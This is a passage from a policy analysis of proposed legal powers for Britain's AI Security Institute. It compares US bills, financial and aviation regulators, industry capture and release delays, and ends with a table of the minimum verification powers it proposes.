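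The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. But its original version (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*) defines a "critical safety incident" broadly, including theft of a model's weights and any loss of control of a model. This definition could cover many break-ins like those of summer 2026 that California's narrower one would probably miss.

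Under MONITOR and FRONTIER, the independence of the verification organisations would depend largely on who chooses and pays them. British financial supervisors can themselves appoint a "skilled person" to review a firm, and bill the firm for the work. Companies normally choose their own financial auditors, which gives the auditor a reason to keep its client happy. EY, one of the world's largest accounting firms, approved Wirecard's accounts for years before €1.9 billion was found to be missing.

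Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors MONITOR, argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He noted that the biggest developers were asking for regulation, but thought legislation was needed to bind every company. METR's researchers already work inside Anthropic by agreement, and a law could require similar access at developers that have not offered it.

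MONITOR's licensing rule would change less in practice than it seems to. OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says this formalised government approval of frontier models. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. A statute could add published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, none of which a developer gets with an informal request. People who distrust government control of AI therefore also have a reason to want legislation.

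The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, but Congress has passed no law requiring them to do so.

All three proposals face obstacles. Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends a month later, when its pending bills lapse, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. SAFE AI is still a discussion draft. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

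Most of SAFE AI's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, models' cyber capabilities would double almost four times before the new evaluators could start work.

### Goodwill and staff

Cooperative developers have given AISI things that a narrow legal demand might not have produced, such as models without safeguards. If the law required access, a developer might provide only what the statute listed, and the institute would then have access to every model but learn less about each one.

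Firms under a legal duty can still cooperate informally, as British financial firms do with the FCA. The EU AI Office also prefers discussion to formal demands, but it has had its powers for only four months, too short a time to tell whether developers become less candid.

Developers' goodwill is also less reliable than it appears. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. According to Muncaster, AISI has since resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

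The effect on staff is harder to predict. Researchers who joined AISI to study new models may not want to draft penalty notices or defend them in court. The small size of the EU AI Office's evaluation unit suggests that legal authority alone does not attract specialists. But access to unreleased models is one of the main things AISI can offer researchers who could earn far more at a company, and a law could make that access dependable. Leaving penalties to another body would avoid most of the staffing problem.

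### Capture by industry

According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, a House of Lords committee warned in 2024 of the danger of capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. The committee asked for stronger governance and transparency in the institute and its parent department.

The concern returned in September 2026, when Anthropic appointed Matt Clifford to a senior lobbying role. Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI and was still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan that this created "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between Anthropic and ARIA, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

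Companies can also influence the law before a regulator exists. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder. Hashim favours strict regulation, so this is a critic's reading, but a company that helps write its own rules has an obvious interest in them.

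Developers would have more reason to lobby an institute with legal powers, because its decisions could cost them billions. But an institute without powers is also under pressure, because it needs the goodwill of the companies it tests to get access to their models. A power to demand access would reduce that dependence, though officials who hope for a job in the industry would still have a reason to please those companies.

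Banking law has partial remedies. In the United States, a senior examiner who leaves the government must wait a year before working for a bank they were responsible for. A similar rule would burden AI researchers, who can fall out of date after a year away from the leading companies. An institute could instead bar staff from testing a recent employer's models.

### Foreign developers and delayed releases

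Britain has no developer that competes with the leading American companies, and Smith argues that it therefore depends on fast access to American and Chinese models, for its security as well as its economy. In October somebody using OpenAI's tools discovered a weakness in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Defenders who get such tools late may take longer to fix weaknesses.

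Smith cites a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, which compared when developers released models in different places. It found that 7% of releases reached Britain later than the United States or not at all. The figure for the European Union was 11%.

Britain had no law that required developers to submit models for testing, so such a law cannot explain the 7% figure for British delays, which Smith attributes to "regulatory friction". Data protection rules, online safety rules and companies' commercial plans could all have contributed. The difference between Britain and the EU is more useful for judging the effect of regulation, because the EU regulates AI more strictly. Even if the EU AI Act caused the whole difference, it would have affected about four releases in every 100. The EU also has stricter competition rules for large technology companies,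 so the Act's effect was probably smaller.

Even so, the delays and refusals aren't trivial. The percentages count a short delay the same as a permanent refusal, and a minor update the same as a major new model. If the four extra cases were the most capable models of the year, British businesses would notice. They have also waited because of American decisions, as British banks did for Mythos.

A testing law could limit the delay it causes by setting a deadline, like the one the SEC has for deciding on a broker's application, and letting a developer release its model once the deadline passed. Testing could also take place while the developer finished its own checks.

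Foreign developers would be harder to regulate. British inspectors could not enter an office in San Francisco without help from American authorities, and excluding a company from the British market would hurt British users. A British power would therefore work better on models that a company wants to sell in Britain than on those it keeps for itself or for American customers. If a Chinese developer published a model's weights, a regulator could still give orders to the British businesses that use the model.

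### Investigators who cannot punish

The best argument against turning AISI into a regulator is that an engineer who knows why a safeguard failed may speak less freely to someone who can fine the company. Governments faced the same problem in aviation, so they separated crash investigators from airline regulators.

In Britain, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes and the Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and pilots. The investigators cannot fine an airline or take away its licence, but they can enter premises, take wreckage and documents, and require people to answer questions. Obstructing them is an offence.

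The law also protects what witnesses tell accident investigators. In August 2015 a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show and killed 11 people. Police who were considering criminal charges asked the High Court for the pilot's statements to the investigators, the investigators' test results, and film from cockpit cameras. In 2016 the court released the film but refused to release the statements and the test results. It reasoned that people would be less willing to talk to investigators if the police could use what they said.

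The United States made its National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, so that the board could criticise the department's agencies. The board can issue subpoenas. Its safety recommendations are not binding, but the transportation secretary has to reply to each one within 90 days. In September 2019, after two Boeing 737 Max aircraft had crashed, the board told the aviation regulator that the safety assessment had not adequately considered how pilots would react to several alarms at once. The regulator had approved the aircraft, so it would have found that criticism harder to make itself.

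These investigators show that a public body can have the power to obtain evidence without the power to punish. The argument about engineers' frankness is therefore a much stronger objection to letting AISI impose fines than to giving it a right to see models and records.

The Wirecard case shows how separation can fail. Germany also separated the examination of accounts from enforcement, but the examining body, FREP, had to rely on the company's cooperation. Air accident investigators do not need to rely on cooperation because they have compulsory powers of their own.

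The comparison with aviation is limited because a crash is public and leaves wreckage, while a developer may be the only witness to an AI incident. Accident investigators also mostly work after the harm and can take a year or more to publish. If AISI found that an unreleased model could disable a hospital's computers, it would have to tell a regulator at once. The developer would know this and might be less open with AISI. The law could still protect engineers' statements while allowing AISI to pass on the test result.

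AISI also runs risky tests, such as the July 2026 exercise in which agents attacked real targets. A separate investigator would be better placed than AISI to judge whether its precautions were adequate.

### The smallest set of powers that would help

The table lists the minimum additions to the law that would stop an unwilling developer from blocking the five steps of verification.

| What an institute cannot rely on now | Legal power that would help | Who could hold it |
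|---|---|---|
| Knowing which models exist | A duty on developers to register their most capable models, including internal ones, and to report serious incidents | The regulator, which shares the information with the institute |
| Getting the genuine model | A right to test a registered model, with and without safeguards, and to check that it matches the version in use | The institute |
| Getting the developer's full evidence | A right to demand records and question staff, with a penalty for false answers | The institute asks, and a court or regulator punishes |
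| Reporting what it finds | Permission to give confidential findings to named bodies at home and abroad, and to publish a summary | The institute |
| Having somebody act | A duty to respond to the institute's findings by a deadline, and an emergency power to stop a model | The regulator |

An institute could do all of this without licensing anyone. Licensing would give a regulator more control, but there is not yet an agreed way for a developer to show that a model is safe. A regulator that had to approve every model might approve them on weak evidence or delay them for months.

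Without a penalty for false answers, a developer could appear to comply with every demand while leaving out a test that went badly. British law already makes misleading a financial regulator punishable by prison, and a similar risk would give a developer's employees a personal reason to be truthful.

A right to enter premises could wait. Most of what an AI inspector needs is on computers to which a developer can give remote access, and a court could issue a warrant if there were grounds to think a company was destroying evidence. Inspectors would still need to know which records to ask for. Protection for whistleblowers, the last of the ten gaps listed by the Commons business committee, would help at little cost, because an employee can point to a test result or a copy of a model that the company has not mentioned.

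The EU AI Office already has most of the powers in the first three rows for models on the European market, though lawyers dispute how far those powers extend to models still in testing. The proposed British clause would grant some of the same powers, but only over AI that essential services depend on. The SAFE AI draft would grant the broadest powers of the US proposals, including over models in internal use.
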